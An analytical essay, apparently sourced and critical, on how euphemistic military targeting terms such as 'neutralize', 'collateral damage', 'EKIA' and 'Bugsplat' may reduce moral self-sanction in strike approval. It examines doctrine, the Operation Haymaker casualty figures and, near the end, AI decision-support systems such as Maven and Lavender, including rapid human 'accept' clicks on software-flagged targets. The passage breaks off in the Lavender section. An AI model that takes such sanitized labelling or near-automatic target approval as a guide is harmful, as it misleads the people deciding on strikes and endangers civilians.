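# Euphemistic Targeting Vocabulary and Moral Disengagement in Lethal Operations

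## What is being claimed: from a word on a screen to an approved strike

Euphemistic targeting vocabulary is the mild or technical language that armed forces use for killing in war, such as "neutralize" for kill and "collateral damage" for dead civilians. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off the self-condemnation that would normally stop them from doing harm. His theory predicts that mild words make harm easier to commit. The resulting claim about military practice is that an officer who reads "neutralize" will approve a strike more readily, or with less self-condemnation, than one who reads "kill". The claim applies equally to words generated by software and words typed by a staff officer.

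An invented example makes the claim concrete. A target nomination is a proposal to strike a person, object or place, which staff send forward for checking and approval. Here is one in literal wording:

> A 500-pound bomb will hit a two-storey house at 0200 to kill the male commander of rocket team 4, who is on the upper floor. The bomb will probably also kill two civilians on the ground floor.

And here is the same nomination in sanitized wording, which keeps the facts but leaves out or softens the killing:

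> Neutralize: commander (male), rocket team 4. Location: upper floor, two-storey house. Weapon: one 500-pound bomb, 0200. Probable collateral damage: two civilians, ground floor.

The two cards describe the same facts only if the reader knows that "neutralize" means kill on this card. An officer who thought it allowed for wounding or capture would be weighing a different proposal, and any extra approvals would come from that misunderstanding. The facts would also change if the second card listed two "enemies" on the ground floor. "Enemy" and "civilian" are status labels, words that assert a fact about who or what a strike would hit. A false status label can mislead even an approver whose conscience is working normally.

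Officers learn from a similar layout. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of teaching slides, shows a card with a target number, a headquarters as the target, a 500-pound bomb as the weapon and "neutralize" as the desired effect. One line reads "CDE: 5 (D:250, N:12)". CDE stands for collateral damage estimation, and level 5 means that someone has estimated casualties. The two figures are evidently for day and night, since the card allows an attack only at night.

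### The steps before and after approval

American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), places each strike in a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of results. The phases can overlap. Different people handle the target during the cycle, and they do not all read the same words about it.

The first stage is detection, in which analysts study an enemy organization as a system and look for the parts whose loss would damage it most, or a sensor picks up something that might be a target. Analysts at this stage have the rawest material: imagery, intercepts, and reports from informants. But the doctrinal vocabulary is already abstract. The American definition of a target is an "entity or object that performs a function" for the adversary. The definition in NATO's *AJP-3.9* explicitly includes persons and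 groups of people, and the United States entered a formal reservation against it as too broad. The American wording sets the default language of the paperwork, but "entity" includes people, so the difference between the definitions proves nothing about anyone's conscience.

Once analysts identify an entity as a potential target, they nominate it for development and open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for intelligence, operational, planning and legal information. This early nomination is a request for more work. The request for a strike comes much later, in a second nomination.

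Targets can be checked through vetting and validation. Vetting is optional, and intelligence agencies do it when the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misidentified a target or that it also serves civilians. The questions they consider concern the target's function. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the manual has commanders ask how an adversary's capability will change if that function is "neutralized, delayed, disrupted, or degraded". In validation, a board advised by a military lawyer checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetters and board members can read the whole folder. Commanders of the air, land and sea components then propose validated targets for a given period, and staff merge the proposals into one prioritized list.

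Trained estimators work out the likely civilian harm. The course syllabus of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) gives them a casualty estimation worksheet, tables of weapon-effect radii and software, so they work in distances and numbers. Jonathan Henry, a US Army captain, explains in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* that the method was designed for buildings and other fixed targets, and that it copes badly with moving targets and does not count civilians who happen to be passing. The "two civilians" on the invented card would therefore be a figure with an unstated error in either wording.

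The estimate informs the decision to strike but does not determine it. French doctrine, from the joint doctrine centre CICDE (2014), treats it as a tool to help the commander weigh the risk to civilians against the expected military advantage. American doctrine likewise rules out deciding by casualty numbers alone. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon has also dropped its non-combatant cutoff values, preset casualty figures that had helped determine who could approve a strike. This discretion matters for the claim about words, because the approver's feelings could not affect the decision if a formula determined it.

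A commander approves the strike, or the Secretary of Defense or the President does if the expected civilian harm exceeds set criteria. By this point staff have condensed each target's folder into a short brief. The commander normally hears a summary of the plan, then accepts, rejects or amends the target list. So the person with the most authority probably reads the fewest words about each target. In urgent cases, which doctrine calls dynamic targeting, a single aircraft may find, identify and attack a target after a much shorter approval process, and the people deciding may have live video and a voice on the radio instead of a written brief.

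The crew then receives orders that give the aimpoint as coordinates with an alphanumeric code, and must confirm the target's identity before firing. Afterwards analysts record whether the weapon hit, what physical or functional damage it did, and whether to strike again.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that anyone studying human control over weapons should start from the whole targeting process. The same advice applies to studying vocabulary, because a label may influence the analyst who first opens the folder, long before a commander sees the brief. A study of commanders alone would miss that influence.

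### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

People acquire moral standards as they grow up and enforce them on themselves through what Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, calls self-sanctions. These are the guilt or self-reproach that people feel, or expect to feel, for breaking their own standards. The expectation matters most for approving a strike because it comes before the act, and people who expect to condemn themselves hold back.

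Self-sanctions do not activate automatically, and a person can leave them inactive while keeping the same moral standard. Bandura's chief illustration is the soldier. He argues that training lets a civilian kill without self-censure by changing what killing means, while leaving the recruit's personality, aggressive drives and moral standards unchanged.

He describes eight mechanisms for this switching-off, which work at four points: the act itself, the person's responsibility for it, its effects, and the victim. The military examples below come mainly from the 1999 article and from Bandura (2017), *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, which applies the scheme to drone strikes.

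| Point | Mechanism | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | Soldiers see themselves as fighting ruthless oppressors |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | A bombing mission becomes "servicing the target" |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Destruction in Vietnam looks minor beside enslavement under Communism |
| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Lower officials leave the decision on a strike to those above them |
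| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | A drone programme divides killing into small tasks that each look harmless |
| Effects | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Defenders of drone strikes play down the civilian dead |
| The victim | Dehumanization | Troops call the enemy "savages" |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | Each side treats its own attack as a reply the enemy forced on it |

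Euphemistic labelling means describing a harmful act in mild or technical words, as in "neutralize the commander", which softens the killing but still refers to the target as a person. Dehumanization means seeing or describing people as lacking human qualities, as animals, objects or vermin. "Kill the vermin" does this while stating the killing bluntly. The two are in separate rows because euphemism changes how the act is described, while dehumanization changes how the victim is seen or described. An experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed, and evidence that degrading words make people harsher is not evidence that "neutralize" does.

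Bandura's categories overlap in practice. He classes "collateral damage" as a euphemism, but the phrase also describes people as damaged objects, which is close to dehumanization. He also classes "enemies killed in action" as a euphemism when officials apply it to unidentified bystanders, although that label is a factual claim about the dead. Even experts can put the same remark in different categories. A British drone crew member called Islamic State fighters the easiest enemy he would ever face, because they executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee (2017), a researcher on the ethics of war at the University of Portsmouth, read the remark as a legitimate comparison in the reply *Drone crews and moral engagement*. Bandura (2017) answered in *Moral disengagement revisited* that the crew member was dehumanizing the enemy.

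Mechanisms also occur together. The card on Van Hoofstat's slide has "neutralize" on one line and, a few lines down, the purpose of reducing the target's capacity to attack the civilian population of Tripoli. That purpose is a moral justification, and possibly a good one. Bandura's strongest claim about language is that justification, sanitizing language and comparison, *taken together*, are the most powerful set of mechanisms. He also cites an experiment on verbal sanitizing by itself, but his ranking doesn't measure the effect of one verb on one card.

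### Four links, each of which can break

For a mild word to lead to an approval as the theory describes, the reader must take in the word, picture the act differently because of it, expect less self-sanction as a result, and therefore become likelier to approve. To illustrate with invented figures, if each step held for seven readers in ten, independently of the others, the word would make approval likelier for about one reader in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). The overall effect can therefore be small even if every step is plausible.

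An approver who looks at the map, the casualty figure and the lawyer's line may not notice the verb. One who has seen "neutralize" on thousands of cards may read it as a plain synonym for "kill", in which case it softens nothing. But Bandura also holds that disengagement builds up gradually over repeated acts, so approving those thousands of cards may already have weakened the approver's self-sanction. Under either account, changing the verb would make no difference to a veteran, so a test on veterans alone could not show which is correct.

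How people picture a strike depends on more than the word used for it. Johnson (2020), in *How War Bypasses Morality*, observes that any action has many descriptions, some of which fail to activate a moral rule the person sincerely holds. For example, somebody who condemns torture may not apply the rule to "enhanced interrogation". That seems right for a reader who has only the description. But a British pilot told Lee about watching one man for weeks, seeing him play with his children and help his wife, and then watching the family's grief when others brought the body home. For that pilot, a word on a card competes with weeks of observation. If sanitized wording works at all, it should work best on people who see little else, so it should affect a commander reading a short brief more than a crew watching through a camera.

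A euphemism can reduce expected guilt only if there is some to begin with. According to Bandura, drone pilots were not distraught over killing combatants when they thought the killing justified, but they were haunted by the deaths of women, children and other civilians. On the invented card, then, there may be little guilt for "neutralize" to remove and more for "collateral damage". A test of the claim should vary the two phrases separately.

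Finally, approval may depend on other factors, such as the rules of engagement, the commander's priorities or the number of available aircraft. Wording can also raise approvals without reducing guilt. Official jargon may suggest that specialists have already checked the target, or make the card quicker to read. More approvals after sanitized wording would show that wording matters, but they would show moral disengagement only if the expected self-sanction had also fallen.

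Most survey research leaves these links unexamined. In *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, Reichert reviewed fifteen studies, eight of which directly measured the relationship between moral disengagement and attitudes to force. People who scored higher on disengagement supported force more. In the most common questionnaire, the Peace Test, respondents rate how far they agree with the use of force under fifteen conditions, so part of the correlation may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Reichert criticizes the studies for relying too heavily on surveys and doing too little to rule out other causes. The studies also do not examine officers deciding whether to approve a target nomination.

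### Psychological cost and how to measure it

Psychological cost means the hesitation a person feels before approving a strike, and the distress, guilt or sense of responsibility they feel during and after. No single instrument measures all of these.

The approval rate is the easiest to count, but it measures the behaviour that guilt is supposed to restrain, rather than the guilt itself. Decision time is closer to a measure of hesitation, but it is ambiguous because a slow approver may be troubled, careful, or trying to work out an abbreviation. Reported guilt is the most direct measure, but its timing matters. Bandura's theory concerns the guilt a person expects before deciding, which a questionnaire given afterwards may not recover. People may also report the guilt they think they ought to feel.

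Measuring felt responsibility takes two questions, because Bandura separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He thinks the most effective functionaries feel a strong sense of duty and no accountability for effects. An officer who answers "yes, I felt responsible" could mean either. Bodily arousal, such as a faster pulse or sweating palms, is harder to fake than an answer on a form, but it does not separate guilt from excitement or fear of making a mistake. Later distress includes moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's moral beliefs. Later distress may matter most to the person concerned, but it is the hardest to trace to a word because so much else happens in between. The US Air Force attributed its drone operators' stress to workload, while Bandura thought that seeing the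 people they killed was a more likely cause.

These measures can change independently. Lee interviewed 72 members of the British Reaper drone community and observed strikes as they happened. The crews had instructions to cause no civilian casualties, and they regularly refused shots. Refusing sometimes meant watching friendly soldiers stay under fire, and Lee attributes the resulting distress to moral *engagement*. Refusing can therefore cause distress, as approving can, and it is the difference between them that affects the decision. A label that reduced both kinds of distress by the same amount would not change the approval rate.

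A euphemism can also reduce the distress of approving a strike without changing the decision. In his answer to Lee, Bandura said disengagement lets soldiers carry out a mission they believe is just without being emotionally devastated by it. Two officers might both approve the invented strike, one after reading "kill" and the other after reading "neutralize", and only the first might lose sleep. The wording would have changed how the officers felt, but not the approval rate or the outcome for the people in the house.

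An easy or frequent approval is also not necessarily a wrong one. Whether the hypothetical strike is right depends on whether the man really commands the rocket team, what his death would achieve, how many civilians are downstairs, and whether a smaller bomb or another night would spare them. An approver can be right or wrong about these questions regardless of how much distress they feel. If sanitized wording raised approvals from 60 in a hundred to 70, the extra ten could be strikes that a careful reviewer would have refused, or lawful ones that squeamish officers had been turning down. To find out which, someone who had not seen the label would have to judge each strike on its facts.

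## Sorting the words: what each one replaces

Unlike the words on the invented cards, real targeting terms rarely come with a plain version beside them, so anyone who wants to judge one has to write the plain version first. That means finding a place where somebody used the term, writing the literal sentence it replaces there, and asking four questions about the difference:

1. Does the term assert a fact that the literal sentence does not?
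2. Does it drop a detail?
3. Does it soften the tone?
4. Does it remove the person who acts?

The first question identifies status labels, and the other three help identify sanitized wording. An editor can fix sanitized wording by rewriting it, but needs evidence about the person to correct a status label. Some terms are both status labels and sanitized wording.

The literal sentence can easily end up harsher than the facts. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, treats "targeted killing" as a more palatable name for assassination. But an executive order bans assassination by US personnel, and Congress has avoided defining the word, so a writer who substitutes it adds a legal accusation that may be wrong. "Deliberately killing a chosen person" is literal without that accusation, and "targeted killing" is barely softer.

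The table applies the questions to seven terms. "Bugsplat" has two rows because writers use it for two different things.

| Term | Literal sentence | Fact asserted | Detail dropped | Tone | Person who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Our bomb will probably kill two civilians. | The victims are not lawful targets | How many, and whether anyone dies | Softer | Removed |
| Neutralize | Kill the commander. | None | Whether he has to die | Softer | No change |
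| Military-age male | A man or teenage boy is standing there. | He is old enough to fight | None | Colder | No change |
| Objective | We are hunting Qari Munib. | None | His name | Colder | Removed |
| Jackpot | We killed the man we were after. | None | Whether he died | Triumphant | Removed |
| EKIA | Our missile killed a man. | He was an enemy | None | Clerical | Removed |
| Bugsplat (software) | The bomb would do damage inside this outline. | None | What the outline measures | Joking | No change |
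| Bugsplat (slang) | Our missile killed a man. | None | That he was a man | Degrading | Removed |

### Collateral damage and neutralize

American doctrine uses "collateral damage" for unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets at the time. The term covers a dead child, a wounded child and a broken window, and the law groups them in the same way. Roe's *‘Bugsplat’ and Fallible Humans*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, gives the rule of proportionality, under which an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

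An officer who records a death as "collateral damage" concedes that the dead person was not a lawful target, so the term includes a status label that favours the victim. The word "damage" sanitizes the death because it does not distinguish a person from a wall.

How much that matters depends on the words around it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any target with a collateral damage estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties, according to a Human Rights Watch report that the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces in its casebook. An estimate of "31 civilian casualties" is about people, although casualties can be wounded as well as dead. Without a number, "collateral damage" might refer only to damaged property.

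"Neutralize" is harder to sort because it is sometimes meant literally. In US Army doctrine, troops neutralize an enemy force when they make its people or equipment unable to interfere with an operation. They can do this by killing, but also by capturing people or jamming a radio. According to a glossary of drone slang from The Intercept, operators call it a "touchdown" when a raid or strike "neutralizes" a target's phone.

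"Neutralize" is accurate if the mission could succeed with the man still alive, and "kill" would then misdescribe the order. If the plan is to drop a 500-pound bomb on the room where he sleeps, "neutralize" leaves out the clear intent to kill him. A reviewer can usually tell from the weapon whether the mission requires his death.

### Military-age male, objective and jackpot

"Military-age male" can be an honest description, because a person's sex and approximate age may be all a viewer can make out from the air. Air Forces Southern, a US Air Force command, says crews on training flights lack the analytical support to identify people beyond those two characteristics.

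"Military-age male" describes age by fitness for war, even though it applies equally to a thirty-year-old farmer and a thirty-year-old gunman. "Man or teenage boy" would report the same observation without mentioning fighting. An officer who goes from calling someone a "military-age male" to calling him an "enemy" has assigned him a status without any new evidence.

In this slang, an "objective" is a person whom forces are trying to kill or capture. Leaked slides from Operation Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, show how the word was used. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes a slide about Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander whose objective name was "Lethal Burwyn".

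The source who leaked the slides told The Intercept that analysts eventually stop using a target's real name, and that this dehumanizes him before anyone asks whether killing him is legitimate. That may be true of the analysts, but the request to strike Munib also included his real name, his supposed rank and the attacks he had allegedly planned, so whoever approved it had more than a code name to go on. An objective name removes the man's identity only when nothing else on the page provides it, and code names also have an ordinary use, which is to keep identities off the radio.

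"Jackpot" means that the force got the person it was after. The Intercept's glossary defines it as killing the intended person, which is too narrow because the Haymaker figures count 13 captured men as jackpots. The word therefore does not distinguish capture from killing. It presents the result as a win, but this does not quite soften a killing, since a person can celebrate a death while knowing that someone was killed. Bandura's euphemistic labelling fits "neutralize" better than "jackpot", and an experiment on one word would provide little evidence about the other.

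### Bugsplat

Newspapers reported in February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, that American planners had a new program called Bugsplat. The fullest account is The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003). Planners had been estimating a bomb's effects by drawing a circle around the target. Bugsplat accounted for the type of bomb, the aircraft, its altitude and the terrain, and drew an irregular blob that looked like a squashed insect. The program was developed by a military analysis centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and took five to ten minutes to run. It had recently acquired a more formal name, FAST-CD (Fast Assessment Strike Tool — Collateral Damage).

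The Village Voice's *Bugsplat*, a hostile column from the same period, quotes the name from an official source, a US Air Force web page that lists a "Bugsplat plot capability for collateral damage estimation" among a program's improvements. According to Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military’s Assassination Problem* (2008), Marc Garlasco, then a leading Pentagon analyst of air strikes, used the software during the invasion. A short Military.com note, *"Bugsplat" Predicts Bombs' Impact* (2003), calls the program "unfortunately-named", but it credits the Washington Post for its facts, so it is not independent confirmation.

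The developers' reason for choosing the name is less certain. Harvard Political Review's *In Sight, in Mind* attributes the name to the shape on the screen. The Village Voice columnist thought the name quite likely referred to what happens to people near the explosion, but offered no evidence.

As the name of a program, "Bugsplat" is a tasteless joke about a diagram. The people using the program knew they were estimating harm to civilians, and its formal name contains the words "collateral damage". Officials told the Seattle Times that the program's more precise outlines could lead commanders to adjust attacks to spare civilians, but could also embolden them to order bigger bombs. If the program changed how many civilians died, the outlines are a much more likely cause than the name.

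The evidence that crews called dead people "bugsplat" is thinner. It consists of statements by writers who do not say how they know:

- An opinion article in Common Dreams (2011) calls it the "official term" for people killed by drone missiles, and says the authorities use it deliberately so that operatives overcome their inhibition to kill.
- Hastings (2012), in *The Rise of the Killer Drones*, a Rolling Stone article, calls it military slang for a man killed by a drone. He explains it by the grainy green video, in which a body looks like a crushed insect.
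- Roe applies it to a successful hit, without a footnote, in an article that has 66 of them.
- The Harvard Political Review has military slang taking the word over from the software.

These accounts differ on whether the term was official, whether it meant a person or a hit, and where it came from. None names a crew member who said it or a document that used it, so the four writers may have picked up a striking word from a single rumour.

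On the other hand, slang seldom leaves a paper trail, and the software shows that the word was available to people who planned air strikes. Some crews probably used it. Crews' own accounts would be needed to establish how many did and whether it affected them. The claim in Common Dreams that somebody chose the word as a psychological tactic needs separate evidence, and the article gives none.

If crews did use the word for the dead, it was dehumanization and not sanitized wording, since there is nothing mild about a splat.

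### EKIA and the Haymaker arithmetic

EKIA stands for "enemy killed in action". Soldiers also use the shorter "KIA", which doesn't specify which side the dead were on. After American helicopters fired on a group of men in Baghdad in July 2007, ground troops reported "eleven Iraqi KIAs", according to the Harvard Political Review. The term was cold, but "EKIA" would have been false because the dead included two Reuters journalists.

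In Operation Haymaker, staff did add the E. The leaked slides include a table for five months of 2012, and The Intercept gives these figures from it:

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |

The raids also captured 61 people. The success rate is jackpots divided by missions, which for airstrikes is 19 ÷ 27, or 70 percent. Dividing jackpots by people killed gives 19 ÷ 155, or about 12 percent. On this count, the other 136 people were not the intended targets of any strike, and staff recorded all of them as EKIA.

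The subtraction assumes that the 155 include the 19 jackpots, but the table doesn't make this clear. If the jackpots were extra, the strikes killed 174 people, and 11 percent of them were the intended targets. Other slides suggest that the 155 do include the jackpots. One shows portraits of 30 men whom the campaign had killed, captured or wounded, and 24 of the portraits have an EKIA stamp. In the record of the strike on Munib, the EKIA total includes the one man killed, though he had not yet been confirmed as the jackpot. So EKIA seems to have covered everyone an airstrike killed, whether or not they were the target.

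Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. According to the source, every mission began as an attempt to find one person, and 70 percent of the airstrikes killed that person. Twelve percent of the dead were intended targets. That share could not have been high, because the average strike killed nearly six people. Even if all 27 airstrikes had killed their targets, with the same number of dead, it would have been only 17 percent.

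But a success rate that ignores how many bystanders a strike kills is a poor guide for the person approving the next strike. It also makes airstrikes look better than raids, although the raids killed two people and brought back prisoners who could be questioned. The percentages alone might lead an approver to prefer airstrikes, even without any euphemisms.

The five months were somewhat worse than the campaign as a whole. Over 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots, which is 16 percent. (The Intercept describes the 35 as a maximum in one passage and a minimum in another.)

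Nobody can tell from the slides how many of the 136 were civilians. Some may have been fighters travelling with their commander, but there are reasons to doubt that all of them were. Larry Lewis, a researcher who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan, in the period he examined, were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. In Kunar, one of the two provinces where Haymaker took place, the US military made condolence payments for 27 deaths in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, including those of at least four children, though the payment records don't show whether Haymaker caused any of them. This evidence makes it likely that the campaign killed some civilians, but it isn't enough to estimate how many, or to call all 136 either civilians or enemies.

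### What rests on the unnamed source

The slides show that staff applied the label to people who were not targets. The account of the rule they followed comes from one man, whom The Intercept describes as a member of the intelligence community who had worked on such operations in Afghanistan. The Intercept withheld his name because the material was classified and the government was prosecuting leakers. He said that staff recorded a dead man of military age as EKIA unless evidence showed that the man was not an unlawful combatant. He thought the unintended dead in these strikes were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys than women and children, though he conceded that staff might sometimes label women and children EKIA too.

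The strike on Munib gives his account some support. A Reaper drone filmed a man whom analysts had linked to Munib through intercepted signals, and its crew fired on him. The record then listed one EKIA, with confirmation of the jackpot pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. The announcement may have been a misleading account of the drone strike. If it was accurate, the man in the video was someone else, already recorded as an enemy. One case can't establish a general rule, but in this one staff recorded a man as an enemy before they had confirmed who he was.

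The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command declined to comment to The Intercept, and a Defense Department spokesperson said the department does not discuss the details of classified reports. The command in Afghanistan also declined, saying the campaign was still classified. Officials would be expected to stay silent whether the source was right or wrong, so their silence shouldn't count for or against the source's account.

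A status label can mislead even when the rest of the sentence is blunt. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser, said that drone strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in the previous year. Tribal leaders, lawyers and researchers disputed this. Brennan used the plain word "death", but whether his statement was true depended on whom the government counted as a civilian, a problem that a rule requiring plain English would not have fixed. The journalist Chris Woods argues, in a book covered by The Intercept (2015), that the whole controversy over civilian numbers came from America's elastic definition of who could be a target.

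### Persons of doubtful status

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, which is the opposite of the default the source described. The protocol had 174 ratifications, according to a 2015 article in The Intercept on the legality of the strikes. The United States signed it but did not ratify it. Under 2009 guidance from the Red Cross, attackers who are unsure whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting must also presume that the person is protected.

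The Pentagon took another view in its law-of-war manual of June 2015, denying that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. Its lawyers argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College who has criticized the Red Cross on related questions, nevertheless wrote that Article 50 is generally thought to reflect customary law. The Pentagon revised the passage in 2023 and now instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

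Even the 2015 position does not justify recording unknown dead as enemies. The manual rejected a presumption that people are civilians when their status is in doubt, but it did not presume they were enemies either, and it prohibited attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status. An accurate entry for Haymaker would have been "155 killed, 19 of them intended targets, status of the rest not established".

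These rules mainly govern the decision to attack, while staff apply EKIA afterwards, so a wrong label in the records does not make a lawful strike unlawful. The fatal mistake happens before the strike. In Kabul in August 2021, an American strike cell mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car. The strike killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general found that officers had misinterpreted the intelligence but had not violated the law, as Roque reported in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. Blunter vocabulary would not have corrected their false belief about Ahmadi.

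Labels applied after a strike can still affect later strikes. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, studies in 2010 and 2018 called for checking the military's estimates of civilian harm against what happened. If staff record the unidentified dead as enemies by default, that check will make the estimates look more accurate than they are. An approver would then trust "probable collateral damage: none" more than the record justifies. Experimenters have directly studied a separate question, how people judge the killing of unidentified bystanders.

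### The case for technical terms

Soldiers have good reasons for much of this vocabulary, the plainest being brevity. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that when a target appeared suddenly in Iraq, staff still made a collateral damage estimate but did it very quickly. Staff who had to write "the number of civilians this bomb would probably kill or injure, and the civilian property it would damage" for every target would have less time to check that it was the right one.

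Terms with fixed definitions also help people who have never met understand each other. An analyst in one country and a pilot in another need to mean the same thing by "collateral damage estimate". This benefit disappears when people don't share the definition. "Neutralize" and "imminent" both have this weakness, and "imminent" sounds alarming but also has a legal meaning. Sarah Knuckey, an international lawyer at Columbia, told The Intercept that the American government had stretched "imminent" beyond its traditional interpretation, which expanded who could be killed and when.

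The strongest reason for using these terms is legal precision. "Two people will die" is literal, but a military lawyer also needs to know whether the two are lawful targets. "Collateral damage: two civilians" makes clear that they are not. Standard methods and terms also make it easier to hold people to account. Charles Dunlap, then the senior lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, told the Seattle Times that tools like Bugsplat would leave a record of the options commanders had, and that those who departed from the tools would have to explain themselves later.

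Official language can be direct about killing, so not every technical term is a euphemism. The Pentagon's test and evaluation office, DOT&E, describes a planning tool that provides "probability of kill" data. "Kinetic" distinguishes bombs and missiles from means such as jamming and hacking, though it sounds like a way of avoiding "violent". The document asking for permission to strike Munib, titled "Request for Kinetic Strike Approval", listed only "Kill Qari Munib" under "desired results".

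Some technical terms are more informative than the everyday words they replace. Mother Jones' *No One Can Agree on What to Call Drones* (2015) recounts that General Martin Dempsey, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, refused to say "drone" or "unmanned aerial systems" and insisted on "remotely piloted aircraft". The military had an interest in this, since an Air Force spokeswoman said that some people found "drone" offensive. Still, "remotely piloted aircraft" makes clear that a person is flying the aircraft, which the public's word "drone" does not. The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar point about "uncrewed", because using that word for the Reaper would force the Air Force to describe the basic crew of an "uncrewed" aircraft.

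Officers disagree about the right term. Roe, a lieutenant colonel, thought "unmanned aerial vehicles" more correct than "drones". His term is as technical as Dempsey's but less clear about who acts.

Everyday words can hide more than jargon does. Special operations forces call their method "find, fix, finish", in which "finish" can mean killing a man or taking him prisoner. According to a Pentagon study that The Intercept obtained, only a quarter of special operations actions in the Horn of Africa ended in capture.

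## What a machine-generated nomination says

People typed or spoke most of the terms sorted so far, but software now supplies part of what an approver reads. This software, called a decision-support system, gathers and ranks information or recommends targets, while a person keeps the formal decision. The American and Israeli armed forces both use such systems, but no complete nomination screen from a real strike seems to be public. Outsiders rely on demonstrations, official statements and accounts from users, many of them unnamed.

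### Maven: detections and "accept"

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, launched in 2017, that applies AI to military intelligence and targeting. Most of its users work in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges many data feeds on one map. In public demonstrations, a point on the map becomes a "detection" and then a workflow item that staff move towards a decision.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. Her 2024 Bloomberg article describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike areas. These details are reasonably reliable, but a demonstration may not match the screens staff use in a war.

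"Detection" is a fairly accurate word. It means that a sensor picked something up, and it isn't a euphemism for killing because nobody has proposed to kill anyone at that stage. It becomes misleading if a later reader treats a detection as an enemy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, retells a case from Manson's book. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who survived, told NPR that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

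If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody was wrong about who was in it. The public record doesn't show what word appeared beside the vehicle on the screen, or whether the commander saw the screen.

The best-known description of an approval comes from a single user. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little view of why the software had flagged them. The word "accept" doesn't specify what the person is accepting. If the click meant that a target was worth a closer look, the word is accurate and the stakes are modest, because vetting and validation can still follow. If it also authorized a strike, the word obscures a decision to kill by making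 it sound like a response to a routine software prompt. Manson's summary leaves this unclear, though the reference to *potential* targets suggests the milder reading.

She also reports that the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds. This is a processing rate, and many people share the work, so it doesn't measure how long one commander spends on a strike.

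Language models could affect the vocabulary of targeting more than its speed. Image-recognition software attaches a short label such as "vehicle", but a language model can write the whole summary, including the verb. Whoever sets up the model could then choose between "kill" and "neutralize" for every user at once. No sample of such text from Maven is public, and it is unclear whether Claude writes any part of a nomination. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, cites American officials who said investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame for a mistaken strike. The article adds that Claude does not directly create targets.

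### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's two best-known systems differ in what they recommend. Lavender marks people, and the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures.

Almost everything publicly known about Lavender's display comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said the software rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked 37,000 people. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior member, mainly to check from a recording that the voice was a man's. A manual check of several hundred names had found about one in ten wrong.

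A companion program, which the sources said was called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his family home. The name is a sick joke and the opposite of a euphemism, because it draws attention to the children in the house.

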